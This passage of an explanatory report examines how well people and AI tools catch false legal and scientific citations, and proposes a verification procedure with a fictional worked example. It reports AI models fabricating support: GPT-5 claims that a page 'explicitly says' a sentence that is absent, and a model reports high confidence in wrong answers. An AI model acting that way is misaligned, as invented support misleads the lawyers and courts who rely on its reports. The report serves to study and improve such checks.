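Obscure cases, which a model has seen less often in training, don't seem to explain the rise. The GPT-4o models cited the most obscure cases, yet one of them had the lowest error rate. The test covers models only up to GPT-5.1, from late 2025, so it can't show whether the models of 2026 do better.

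### Finding planted errors

The Princeton team then tested whether AI can find false citations in someone else's text. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 AI-written statements of what a case had decided, 258 of them wrong. The combined set of 1,300 covers the five kinds of error described at the start.

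Most of the systems worked as agents, meaning that the model chose each step itself, up to a limit of 30. It could look up a citation in CourtListener, open the decision, search its text or search the web. After each step it updated a list of the citations, quotations and claims it had confirmed, rejected or not yet settled.

The researchers measured each system's recall and precision on 390 of the excerpts. Recall is the share of real errors that a check finds, and precision is the share of its warnings that are real errors. As an agent with search tools, GPT-5 had a recall of 84.4% and a precision of 40.8%, so about three in five of its warnings were false. Without the tools, its recall was 58.2%. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the newer model Opus 4.8, had a recall of 62.8% and a precision of 76.1%.

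GPT-5 found all the non-existent cases and mismatched names. The non-existent cases were rather easy to spot because the researchers had given them made-up reporter series, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th". The fake *Varghese* decision in *Mata* instead cited a real volume and page that belonged to another case, but GPT-5 should catch that kind of error too, since it amounts to a mismatched name.

GPT-5 found 95.2% of the altered quotations, although the researchers had changed only a word or two in each. It found 83.2% of the misstated holdings but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. Claude Code found 93.5% of the non-existent cases, 71.7% of the altered quotations and 66.4% of the misstated holdings.

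Some of GPT-5's misses had little to do with legal judgement. Of those the researchers analysed, 36.7% happened because the agent ran out of steps, often after repeating a search that had already failed. Another 30.6% were lapses in reliability, such as stopping before it had checked every citation. Allowing more steps would help with the first problem but take more computation. GPT-5 already took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, and half the excerpts had no more than two citations, while the longest brief the researchers collected had over 1,000.

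### Why most warnings would be false in practice

About a quarter of the benchmark's 4,499 citations are false. The software's precision would be lower on ordinary briefs, which have far more correct citations to flag by mistake for each false one.

The table applies the two systems' scores to 1,000 citations. It assumes that the shares of false and correct citations each system flags stay the same wherever it is used. On that assumption, GPT-5 flags about 40% of correct citations and Claude Code about 6%. These estimates are rough because the researchers counted flagged passages, and one citation can have several.

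| False citations per 1,000 | GPT-5: errors caught | GPT-5: false alarms | GPT-5: precision | Claude Code: errors caught | Claude Code: false alarms | Claude Code: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 246 (as in the benchmark) | 208 | 301 | 41% | 155 | 49 | 76% |
| 50 | 42 | 380 | 10% | 31 | 61 | 34% |
| 10 | 8 | 396 | 2% | 6 | 64 | 9% |

If one citation in a hundred is false, a lawyer using GPT-5 would investigate about 50 warnings for each real error, and few people would keep taking the warnings seriously.

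Better data would remove some of the false alarms. CourtListener lacks roughly a tenth of the real citations in the briefs, mostly ones that use Westlaw's or Lexis's own numbering. Of the 132 correct citations of this kind in the test, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, flagged 65.9% as false, and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. Schwartz made the opposite mistake in *Mata* when he couldn't find "Varghese" and assumed it was real but unpublished.

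If nobody can confirm a citation, the lawyer should remove it from the brief rather than guess whether it is real. GPT-5 left 33 of the 132 citations unresolved, which is more useful than a wrong verdict. Steven Feldman, a solo practitioner, filed some of his citations without verifying them. He told another lawyer that he had been unable to check them because he had given up a database subscription. Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* (2026) reports that a federal judge in New York decided to enter a default judgment against his client after three episodes of false citations.

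### Right case, wrong page

Page numbers were also hard to check because a fifth of the decisions that the Princeton agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. But access to the text is only part of the problem. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gave models the text of the cited page and asked whether it supported the claim. He swapped in a different case in some items and changed only the page number in others.

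The models caught nearly all the swaps when the new case came from an unrelated document, but they missed many of the wrong pages. The table shows three of the fourteen configurations, tested on citations from court opinions. The "strict" columns give results for a prompt with instructions to look for any quoted words on the page and not to accept a page merely because it covered the right topic.

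| Model | Unrelated cases caught | Wrong pages caught | Wrong pages caught, strict | False alarms | False alarms, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8% | 59.8% | 73.2% | 13.1% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 56.3% | 67.7% | 11.0% | 13.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 36.5% | 51.5% | 4.1% | 5.1% |

The stricter prompt helped, but it also made the models more likely to flag correct citations as wrong. The models did better on legal briefs, where Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 82.7% of wrong pages with the ordinary prompt. All these figures probably understate performance a little, because some of the "wrong" pages may support the claim. Three legal analysts who reviewed a sample agreed with the answer key 84% to 88% of the time.

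The explanations are more worrying than the scores, because a lawyer who reads the software's explanation instead of the page would be more confident in a bad citation. In one item, a brief quoted a decision as holding that courts must read statements in context, but the page GPT-5 received was about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrote that the page "explicitly says" a sentence that isn't there. About two-thirds of the misses that Verma examined included similar invented support.

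Software can catch many of these errors without a language model. In 92% of the cases where GPT-5 accepted a wrong page for a citation with a quotation, the quoted words were missing from that page. A text search that allowed for brackets and omitted words would have caught those cases. It makes sense to use a text search to check exact wording and the model to check meaning.

Nobody appears to have published a citation-checking test of the flagship models available in late 2026. Those models may well do much better, but a more capable model is not always a better checker. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 36.5% of wrong pages, compared with 44.3% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, although it also raised fewer false alarms.

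### Asking a second model

Demir's October 2026 test, described earlier, does use recent models. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the most cautious of the six language models but still often picked a wrong holding when the right one was missing.

Asking a model how sure it is is not a reliable way to catch its wrong answers. In a pilot, Demir asked GPT-6 Luna to state its confidence with each answer. When none of the listed holdings was right and it picked one anyway, its stated confidence averaged 91%.

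Adding a second model helped more. Demir tested "decision models", a new type that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. Under one policy, software accepts Gemini's answer only if Perplexity's decision model, pplx-decider, picks the same option, and otherwise sends the item to a person. This added about 1% to the cost.

| Policy | Wrong citations | Needless reviews | Correct |
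|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash alone | 18.4% | 3.0% | 78.5% |
| Accept only if both models agree | 9.4% | 12.7% | 78.0% |

A needless review is one where the right holding was on the list. Whether the second policy is better depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than a needless review. If it is *k* times as bad, the harm per hundred items, counted in needless reviews, is 18.4*k* + 3.0 for Gemini alone and 9.4*k* + 12.7 for the pair. The two are equal when 9.0*k* = 9.7, so the pair is better once *k* exceeds about 1.08.

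Almost any lawyer would accept that, since a needless review means reading one more source. But the right holding was missing from 31% of the test items, probably more than in normal research. Needless reviews happen only when the right holding is present, so if it were missing less often, the break-even value of *k* would be higher.

The pair still misses many errors. Both models chose the same wrong holding in 9.4% of items, so their agreement does not prove that a holding is correct. If a wrong citation is ten times as harmful as a needless review, the best policy for most pairs of models sends more than half of all items to a person, which reduces wrong citations to about 2% or less. As the harm from an error grows, the best policy approaches having a person check everything.

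### Research tools with real cases behind them

Legal publishers sell AI tools that search the publisher's own database before answering, which should greatly reduce the number of invented cases. *Hallucination-Free?*, a Stanford study published in 2025, tested such products as they were in 2024. According to Demir, they hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, although vendors had marketed some of them as free of hallucinations. These rates are old, and they measure the share of queries, not of citations in a finished brief.

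Two cases from 2026 show that the problem persists. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), Steven Howe, a court-appointed lawyer, was appealing the longer sentence his client had received for a leading role in drug trafficking. A member of Howe's staff uploaded the trial court's documents to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI platform, to produce a first draft of the brief, which Howe then worked on for six hours. The judges became suspicious when they saw the brief's file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results".

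The three citations that troubled the court were all to real authorities, so a look-up would not have flagged them. But the quotations attached to them were invented, which a text search would have exposed. The brief also claimed that an earlier decision, *Washington*, had reversed a similar sentence increase, when it had upheld one. Reading *Washington* would have shown that it weighed against Howe's client.

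Howe had practiced for 40 years without being disciplined, and he admitted the errors promptly. The Sixth Circuit still refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. His client had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs. The judges warned that lawyers must understand a tool's risks even when it comes from a trusted legal publisher.

The other case is *Mercante v. Tarzia*, the October 2026 example from Demir mentioned at the start. It involved unconfirmed legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool. Users may be more tempted to skip checking when a tool comes from a trusted brand, because they know that the database behind it is real.

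The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *The Growing Misuse of Gen AI in Federal Court* gives an earlier count of at least 147 federal cases involving misused AI. The programs involved included CoCounsel and Lexis+ AI, but less often than general chatbots. The legal tools may be more accurate, but the difference may also reflect who uses them, since 85 of the cases involved people without lawyers, who are unlikely to subscribe to them.

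A working link in a legal database shows only that something exists at the cited volume and page, not that it is the case named in the citation. When judges quote fake citations in their opinions, Westlaw and Lexis try not to link them, but UNC Law Library reports that both have occasionally linked a fake case to the real case with the same citation.

### Screening references in science

Scientific references are easier to screen in bulk because large open databases list papers by title, so software can flag invented references, like the citations in *Mata*, without anyone having to read the paper. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) screened 17,842 papers from leading language technology conferences and workshops in 2024 and 2025. Software extracted the references and flagged any title without a close match in a database. People then opened the original papers and searched the web before calling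 a reference hallucinated. According to the study's subtitle, 300 papers were affected, or about 1.7%.

Human checking removes a lot of false suspicion. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of research on computing education, found 464 suspicious references, but the researchers could confirm only 30 of them, about one in fifteen, as hallucinated. Those 30 were in 14 papers. The researchers were deliberately conservative, so some of the other 434 may also be fake. But an editor who rejected papers because of unconfirmed flags could accuse many innocent authors.

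Confirmed cases at SIGCSE TS, a large conference in the field, rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026. One paper at another conference had 7.

Matching titles also misses some fakes. One reference in *Testing Our Foundations* had a real title and the correct venue, but every author was wrong. A program that compares only titles would pass it, so it should compare names and dates too. Neither kind of match shows whether a paper supports the claim it is cited for, which is harder to check in science as well as in law.

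### Replacing the human check or directing it

There is a serious case for letting software take over the checking. People check poorly when they are tired or trust the draft, as the doctors in Biro's experiment showed. The Princeton agents found more than ten errors in the original appeal briefs that the lawyers had missed before filing, including "Fuentes v. Shervin" for *Fuentes v. Shevin*. Software can also look up the thirtieth citation as carefully as the first, provided it doesn't reach its step limit. No study seems to have compared software with experienced human checkers on the same briefs, so nobody can say with confidence that people do better.

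But the measured error rates are still too high for software to work alone. Suppose that 5% of citations are false, independently of one another. A brief with 30 citations then has a 79% chance of containing at least one false citation. If a person investigates every warning, fixes every real error and checks nothing else, the chance that a false citation reaches the court falls to 21% with GPT-5's recall and 43% with Claude Code's.

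By the same figures, about one in 74 of the citations that pass GPT-5's check would still be false, so a lawyer would have to open roughly 74 sources, on average, to find one false citation. Skipping these citations is reasonable only if that work would be a greater burden than the harm from one false citation. Opening a source usually takes minutes, while a false citation can lead to a fine of thousands of dollars or lose the client's case, so a careful lawyer should still read the sources. Skipping them could become reasonable with a model that missed far fewer errors.

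Software can already do nearly all the checking for invented cases and mismatched names, with a person handling whatever it cannot resolve. A text search can do the same for quotations. A person still has to read a decision to judge whether it supports an argument, and a software warning on this point is best used as a reason to look again.

People may assume that a fact or citation is correct because the software did not flag it. The British breast-screening readers described earlier found fewer of the cancers that the AI had failed to mark than they did when working without it. If the software flags four of the 30 citations in a brief, a lawyer may read those four closely and barely glance at the other 26, which is where any errors the software missed would be.

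## How to build a check that works

Having people work from a list of every claim is the simplest way to make sure they also check the citations that software did not flag. A workable procedure has seven steps, and courts, hospitals or software companies already use most of them in some form.

1. Save the draft under a version number and list every factual claim and citation in it. A sentence with two facts gets two entries.
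2. Rank the entries by the harm an error would do. A claim that decides the case, or the dose a patient takes, goes at the top.
3. Open the authoritative source for each entry. Search for it independently instead of clicking a link in the draft, because an AI system can invent links too.
4. Compare the draft with the source on five points: whether the source exists, whether it is the one named, whether the quoted words match, whether they are on the cited page, and whether the source supports the claim.
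5. Record the result at once, including the passage that supports the claim.
6. Hold the document until every entry passes. If nobody can confirm a claim, take it out.
7. Recheck anything that changes afterwards, and any other claim that depends on it.

The five comparisons match the five kinds of citation error described at the start. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson point out in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that a database look-up can check for only the first two. The other three matter more now. According to AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle*, the Fifth Circuit observed in February 2026 that the problem is often false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases.

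Since 1 September 2026, the Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 275/26* (2026) has required whoever signs a factum (a written argument) for Ontario's courts to certify that every authority is authentic and every quotation accurate. The previous version covered only authenticity. Neither version requires the signer to certify that the authorities support the argument.

The block in step six has to be automatic, because people can notice an error and still approve the document. *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* describes a radiotherapy example in which a therapist pointed out every planted error in a set of CT scans, then got distracted and approved all the scans anyway. A filing system that refuses any document with a failed entry would prevent this.

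### A worked example

Suppose that a tenant's lawyer uses AI to draft the following paragraph. The cases, the tenant and the "State Reports" are all fictional.

> A landlord who knows that a flat has no heating must repair it within a reasonable time. *Alder v. Finch*, 212 State Rep. 88, 91. A court may reduce the rent "for every day that the heating is off". *Dunn v. Pryce*, 241 State Rep. 60, 66. Ms Okoro had no heating for 19 days. City inspection report, page 2. She did not have to complain in writing. *Moss v. Harbour Homes*, 230 State Rep. 415, 418.

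The landlord's duty ranks highest, because without it Ms Okoro has no claim. The rule on reducing the rent and the number of days come next, since they determine how much money she gets. A colleague, RS, checks the paragraph in that order and finds three of the four citations faulty. The drafter corrects the paragraph, and RS checks the new version.

| Version | Claim | Source opened | Passage relied on | Checker | Time (2 March) | Result |
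|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Landlord must repair heating in a reasonable time (*Alder*) | State Reports, volume 212, page 88; search by name | None | RS | 10:05 | Fail: the page belongs to *Reed v. Cole*, and no *Alder v. Finch* turns up |
| 1 | Rent falls "for every day that the heating is off" (*Dunn*) | *Dunn v. Pryce* | Page 66: "for every day after notice that the heating is off" | RS | 10:14 | Fail: the quotation omits "after notice" |
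| 1 | No heating for 19 days | City inspection report | Page 2: "no heating, 3 to 21 January inclusive" | RS | 10:21 | Pass |
| 1 | No need to complain in writing (*Moss*) | *Moss v. Harbour Homes* | Page 418: "having seen the broken boiler, he needed no letter" | RS | 10:33 | Fail: covers only a landlord who has seen the fault |
| 2 | Landlord must repair heating in a reasonable time (*Keane v. Lowell*, 219 State Rep. 301, 304) | *Keane v. Lowell* | Page 304: "within a reasonable time of learning of the failure" | RS | 14:02 | Pass |
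| 2 | Rent falls "for every day after notice that the heating is off" (*Dunn*) | *Dunn v. Pryce* | Page 66, same words | RS | 14:09 | Pass |
| 2 | Ms Okoro gave notice on 8 January | Her email to the landlord | "The heating has been off since the 3rd" | RS | 14:12 | Pass |
| 2 | No heating for 13 days after notice | Her email; city inspection report | Email dated 8 January; report, page 2 | RS | 14:15 | Pass |

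A look-up would have caught only *Alder*. *Dunn* and *Moss* both exist, with the right names and pages.

The correction to *Dunn* shows why the last step covers claims that depend on an edit. The figure of 19 days was accurate and passed the first check, but under the corrected account of *Dunn* the rent falls only for days after notice, and there were 13 of those. If RS had rechecked only the entries that failed, nobody would have looked at the number of days again, and the brief would have claimed six days too many. The drafter also deleted the sentence about *Moss*, since Ms Okoro had complained in writing anyway.

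### What makes a source authoritative

*Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (High Court of Justice, 2025), the English case about fake citations, lists sources that lawyers should check AI research against, including the government's database of legislation, the National Archives' database of judgments, the official Law Reports and the databases of reputable legal publishers. Ontario has a similar list. Under *O. Reg. 384/24* (Government of Ontario, 2024), courts presume that an authority is authentic if it appears on a government or court website, on the free database CanLII or with a commercial publisher, unless there is evidence to the contrary.

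Somebody accountable for the record publishes each of these sources, and none of them depends on the draft. An AI system's summary of a case meets neither condition. For plain facts, the best source is usually the one closest to the event, such as a recording of an interview or the laboratory's own test result. A colleague's memo about the recording also needs checking.

Even reputable databases now contain fake citations, because judges quote them when they punish the lawyers who filed them. Westlaw and Lexis briefly carried the text of *Varghese*, with links to other fake cases, before replacing the text with an image. According to UNC Law Library, both now put a warning on such rulings. In June 2026 Lexis was introducing a pink warning triangle and planned to label each suspect citation with the kind of hallucination.

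The fake names remain in the rulings, however, so a hurried checker who searches for an invented case may see its name, court and citation in a trusted database and mark it as real. An invented name can also resemble that of a real case, such as *Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical Holdings* from 2008. The checker should therefore open the decision itself, not just a ruling that mentions it, and match its parties, court and date.

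Judges seem to have avoided this trap with *Varghese*. Only one other court has cited it, and did so to describe the danger of hallucinated cases. But *Varghese* is the most famous fake case in American law, and a checker is less likely to recognise an obscure one.

### One checker or two

The drafter knows the argument and can fix a bad citation quickly, but also expects the text to be right. A second person has less reason to trust it. The closest evidence on whether a second person helps comes from hospitals, many of which require two nurses to check high-risk drugs before giving them to a patient.

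The evidence for double-checking is weak. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip double-checks and what helps. It also cites an earlier review that found only three good-quality studies of double-checking. One associated it with fewer errors, one found no association, and the third measured only how often nurses did it. In observational studies, nurses carried out between about half and nearly all of the required checks. Two checkers may each rely on the other, and a junior nurse may hesitate to question a senior one. In a simulation with planted errors, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff performed a median of one of the seven parts of a double-check.

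This is a good reason not to expect results from adding a second signature. It is a weaker argument against an independent second check, because researchers in many studies counted a signature as a check without finding out what the second nurse had done. Zhao and colleagues recommend defining independent checks clearly and reserving them for higher-risk situations.

Research in radiotherapy gives some support for combining different kinds of check. *Development and validation of a checklist* (Nealon, Court and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which physicists' reviews of treatment plans caught 63% of errors, while those reviews together with checks by doctors, therapists and measuring equipment caught 97%. In *Development and evaluation of an automated report‐based chart checking tool*, Semeniuk and Wroe (2026) ran software on 159 plans that physicists had already approved. The software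 found errors in about 37% of them, mostly minor ones such as a mismatch between the scans a doctor had prescribed and those on the schedule.

A sensible arrangement is for one person to check every entry and a second to recheck the highest-ranked ones without seeing the first person's results. The second checker needs the authority to stop a partner's brief from being filed. A lawyer who works alone can use software for the second check, but not in place of her own. The District Court of New South Wales' *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024) forbids verification by generative AI alone.

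The signer remains responsible, whoever does the checking. The English court held that the duty to check also falls on lawyers who rely on other people's AI research. Ontario lets a lawyer authorise someone else to sign the certificate, which could be useful if that person opened the sources.

### Every claim or a sample

A sample can easily miss the one or two bad citations in a brief, as the earlier arithmetic showed. Some hospital evidence also seems to favour checking everything. *Medical error in neonatal units*, an Italian survey of 89 units, found that units that double-checked only high-risk drugs during preparation had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors compared with units that double-checked all drugs.

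But the survey probably doesn't show that partial checking causes errors. Units with no double-check had only 1.65 times the odds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It would be strange if checking the most dangerous drugs were worse than checking none. Units that had many errors may have introduced checks in response, or some units may report errors more honestly.

Sampling makes more sense for a client deciding whether to accept a finished report, as in Deloitte's case.

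### A signature for each claim

Many certificates cover a whole filing in one statement. For example, a judge in Jacksonville, Florida, requires filers who use AI to certify that "the filer or another human" has reviewed the AI's text (*In re* order on generative AI, U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida). The order doesn't require filers to identify the other human. Some law firms may rely on even broader statements. In *Verify, Guide, Train*, Robinson, Dickens and Gershenfeld (2026) advise firms to require periodic certifications that lawyers are using AI properly. Such certifications may remind people of the policy, but they can't show whether anyone checked a particular brief.

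The evidence for prompting people item by item is better. Nealon and colleagues asked eight physicists to review radiotherapy plans that software had drafted, half of which contained a planted error. The physicists caught 68% of the errors without a checklist and 88% with one (*p* = 0.02), but they all used the checklist in the second round, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The researchers then randomly assigned medical physics residents to work with or without a shorter checklist. Those with it caught 70% of the errors and the others 53%, but with only 14 residents the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08).

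The checklist's length also matters. The first version had 90 items, and 80% of the physicists said it was too long. The researchers cut it to 18 by removing items that repeated the normal review and keeping those aimed at the software's likely mistakes. A verification log should be equally selective. Its most useful field is probably the passage relied on, because a checker has to find the passage to copy it but can tick a box without opening the source. Judge Cronan applies a similar principle in his certification, which includes the steps taken.

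### Copies or links

In December 2025, National Law Review's *Preventing Fabricated AI Legal Authorities* proposed that courts require every citation to include a working link to an official source or a reputable database. A lawyer who tries to link an invented case should find no source to link to, and the judge can click through to the real ones.

Tyler Maulsby, who helped defend Schwartz in *Mata*, doubts that this would work. In Law360's *Attys Split Over Mandatory Hyperlinks To Curb Fake AI Cases*, he objects that AI can create a fake web address and that most leading legal AI tools already supply links, which lawyers may not open. eDiscovery Today's *Will Requiring Mandatory Hyperlinks* (2026) adds that a working link doesn't prove that the source contains the cited information. The proposal also exempts people without lawyers unless a judge orders otherwise, and such people account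 for about 60% of the American cases in Charlotin's database.

Another proposal would have lawyers file a copy of every case they cite. The court's filing system would compare the copies with the citations and reject any brief with a case missing. National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) argues that a hallucinated case has no text and so "could never pass this authentication". But in *Mata*, when Castel ordered copies of the missing cases, Schwartz got ChatGPT to write them, and LoDuca filed them. Software that matched only names and citations would have accepted those copies.

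Copies work better if the checker downloads them directly from an authoritative source and marks the passage relied on, which goes slightly beyond the printouts Judge Wingate now requires. Copies also preserve what a web page contained on the day of the check. Links are more convenient for the reader, and a brief can include both.

### AI drafts or all documents

A check limited to AI-written text works only if someone knows which text AI wrote. LawNext's *Clearbrief Launches Cite Check Report* (2025) notes that in many sanctions cases the partners did not know that anyone had used AI. Clearbrief has an interest in this point because it sells checking software, but the same thing happened at K&L Gates in *Lacey*.

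Definitions create more gaps. The New South Wales practice note requires verification only when someone has used generative AI. According to Clayton Utz's *Learned Friend or just a Large Language Model?*, the Federal Court of Australia also ties its requirement to AI use. The New South Wales note exempts tools that only correct grammar or help with formatting. Yet Grammarly has been involved in court incidents, and in *Concord v. Anthropic* Claude gave a real article the wrong title and authors while formatting the reference. The exemption doesn't cover tools that generate "substantive content", so a court might still apply the rule to these mistakes, but the tool's user would not expect it to.

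There is little reason to exempt human drafts from the check, because people make plenty of errors without AI. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies of whether medical papers represent their sources correctly. About 16.9% of the roughly 32,000 references were wrong in some way, and 8.0% seriously misrepresented the source. The references date from 1984 to 2022, so almost none of the errors can have come from ChatGPT, and the rate did not improve over that time. Legal briefs may be better or worse. A single rule for all documents also avoids arguments over what counts as AI.

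### Testing the checkers with planted errors

An organisation can estimate how many errors its checkers miss by planting some and counting how many they find. Software companies have long done this with bugs. Steve McConnell's *Gauging Software Readiness With Defect Tracking* (1997) gives the formula:

estimated real errors = real errors found × (errors planted ÷ planted errors found)

Suppose a law firm plants 20 errors in copies of its draft briefs. The checkers catch 14 of them and also find 14 real errors. They caught 70% of the planted errors, so if they caught the same share of the real ones, there were 14 ÷ 0.7 = 20 real errors in total, and about six probably remain.

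The estimate assumes that planted and real errors are equally hard to spot. If the checkers caught only half of the real errors, there were 28, and 14 remain. Planting only 20 errors also makes the estimate imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 46% to 88%, which would leave 2 to 17 real errors.

Radiotherapy tests show that some errors are much harder to catch than others. Without the checklist, Nealon's physicists caught only 25% of the plans with the wrong overall dose level, and none of the residents noticed that one plan failed to cover the intended target. In the hazard-testing study, every physicist missed a planted set of missing CT slices. Almost any checker would score well on errors as obvious as Draft One's sentences about squirrel spies. A law firm should plant the kinds of error that its own briefs have contained, such as a page number that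 is off by three or a quotation missing the word "not", and report the catch rate for each kind separately.

McConnell warns that people often forget to remove planted errors, or introduce new ones while removing them. The firm should therefore plant them in a copy that nobody can file. Nealon and colleagues planned to let staff use the planning software only after they had caught every planted error in a set of test plans.

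Two checkers working independently can make a similar estimate without planted errors. If one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15. Together they have found 14, so about one remains. The estimate will be too low if some errors are so subtle that both checkers tend to miss them.

### Confidentiality, privilege and false entries

A detailed log contains sensitive information. The log for a medical message may repeat a patient's diagnosis, so it needs the same protection as the chart. Uploading a draft to a public chatbot to check it adds another risk. The New South Wales practice note warns that such tools may not preserve confidentiality or legal privilege, which protects certain communications and documents from disclosure. It also restricts what lawyers may enter into them, including material handed over under a subpoena.

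A lawyer's log may also reveal mistakes in the first draft and the authorities she considered and dropped. American law generally protects documents that lawyers prepare for a lawsuit, but it is unclear how far this would protect a log, especially if the lawyer relies on it to show she was careful. Judges may want to see at least part of it. *Guidelines Gen AI*, written for judges in New South Wales, allows them to ask lawyers how they verified a document. Expert witnesses there who get permission to use AI must normally attach a record of how they used it, including any prompts.

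The safest approach is to write the log as if a judge will read it. It should record the source, the passage and the result, while opinions about the strength of the case belong in separate notes. RS's entry on *Moss*, for example, describes what the decision covers and leaves out tactics.

The more serious weakness is that people can fill in a log without checking anything. Zhao and colleagues point out that a documented double-check isn't necessarily independent or attentive. Automatic records help, such as those made by Semeniuk and Wroe's software, which puts the staff's initials and the time on each report, partly in case someone changes the plan later. If a log shows that someone verified thirty authorities in four minutes, a supervisor has reason to ask questions. But a time stamp can't show that the checker understood the source, so the supervisor should also pick a few entries at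 random, open the sources and see whether the recorded passages support the claims.

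## What checking costs and who pays

The hours needed to keep a careful verification log probably cost around a thousand dollars for an ordinary brief, while penalties in some well-known cases run to tens of thousands. But a lawyer who skips the check may never face a penalty, and the checking is then left to opponents, court staff and judges, who may not do it either.

### When a check pays for itself

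Suppose that a share *e* of citations are false and a check catches a share *d* of them. Each false citation that gets through causes a loss *L*, and checking one citation costs *c*. The check pays for itself when

*e* × *d* × *L* > *c*

The break-even loss per false citation is therefore *c* ÷ (*e* × *d*).

If a lawyer charges $300 an hour and spends six minutes on each citation, checking costs $30 per citation, or $900 for a brief with 30 citations. Suppose the lawyer catches 90% of the false ones. At the 1.23% error rate that Liu and colleagues measured for a 2024 ChatGPT model, checking breaks even if each false citation would otherwise cause an average loss of $30 ÷ (0.0123 × 0.9), or about $2,700. At the 6.57% they measured for GPT-5.1, the break-even loss is just over $500.

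The time, the fee and the catch rate are illustrative, and no published study seems to have timed lawyers checking citations. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest measurements, which come from debt cases in Los Angeles. When a debtor doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, and court attorneys check that the request meets more than a dozen legal requirements. The attorneys spend about four minutes per case. Law students trained by the researchers took 14.1 minutes to apply detailed guidelines to a case.

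These checkers had the documents in front of them and were not looking up case law, so their times are only a rough guide to how long checking citations takes. The table still uses those times for citations, at $300 an hour and a 90% catch rate.

| Time per citation | Where the time comes from | Cost of 30 citations | Break-even loss at 1.23% | Break-even loss at 6.57% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Assumption: a quick look-up | $150 | $450 | $85 |
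| 4 minutes | Los Angeles court attorneys, per case | $600 | $1,800 | $340 |
| 6 minutes | Assumption: finding and reading the passage | $900 | $2,700 | $510 |
| 14.1 minutes | Trained law students, per case | $2,115 | $6,400 | $1,200 |

Both error rates include only invented cases and mismatched names, which a look-up can expose. The longer checks also catch false quotations and misused cases, so they are better value than the table suggests. The break-even point depends as much on the catch rate as on the fee. If a lawyer caught only a third of the errors, as the doctors in Biro's experiment did, the six-minute check would break even at about $7,300, assuming the lower error rate.

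A false citation can easily cost more than any of these amounts if it loses the client an important motion, but it may cost almost nothing if it supports a point nobody disputes. This is another reason to start by checking the claims that decide the case.

### Does checking use up the time AI saves?

Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that the net value of AI to lawyers is "often negligible" because the more work they hand to it, the more they have to verify by hand. Lawyers must not mislead a court, and AI models cannot determine whether a statement is true and don't show how they arrived at it. eDiscovery Today's *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2026) summarises the argument by identifying the cost of verifying text, not the speed of generating it, as the bottleneck in serious legal work.

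Yuvaraj calls this a hypothesis in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025). A critic in Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) objects that he has no data on how long verification takes. The critic adds that lawyers have always had to verify junior colleagues' memos and experts' reports, and that many litigators never read the cases they cite. Another lawyer replied in the comments that an invented case is different, because someone can spend a long time searching for it and never find it.

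Only the extra checking that AI makes necessary should be attributed to it, because a lawyer who finds a case in a textbook still has to read it. That extra work is real, but a checker can limit it by ending the search early and deleting the citation.

Randomised trials offer a partial test. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first, which used GPT-4. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) compares working without AI to using either o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, or Vincent AI, a tool that draws on real legal sources. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) gives detailed results from that trial. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a newer trial by Nicholas Bednar and three colleagues. In the trial by Worledge and colleagues,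 the task was checking.

| Trial | Participants | Time with AI | Quality with AI | What the timing covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 59 law students | Large, consistent savings | Slightly and unevenly better | The whole task |
| Schwarcz and colleagues | 127 law students, six tasks | In five tasks, 12–28% less with o1-preview and 14–37% less with Vincent AI | In four tasks, 10–28% better with o1-preview and 8–15% better with Vincent AI | The whole task |
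| Bednar and colleagues | About 100 law students | Faster | 50–70% better at combining sources | Work from five supplied sources |
| Worledge and colleagues | 66 law students, 12 debt cases each | 25.9% less per requirement | 6.0% more accurate | Checking |

Schwarcz and colleagues also report productivity gains of 50% to 130% in five tasks. A 37% cut in time would raise output per hour by only 59%, so the higher figures presumably include better quality as well as speed.

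The times reported for the drafting tasks don't separate checking from the rest of the work. The students' finished assignments still contained 11 hallucinations with o1-preview and 3 with Vincent AI, so whatever checking they did was incomplete. A thorough check would have reduced the time saved.

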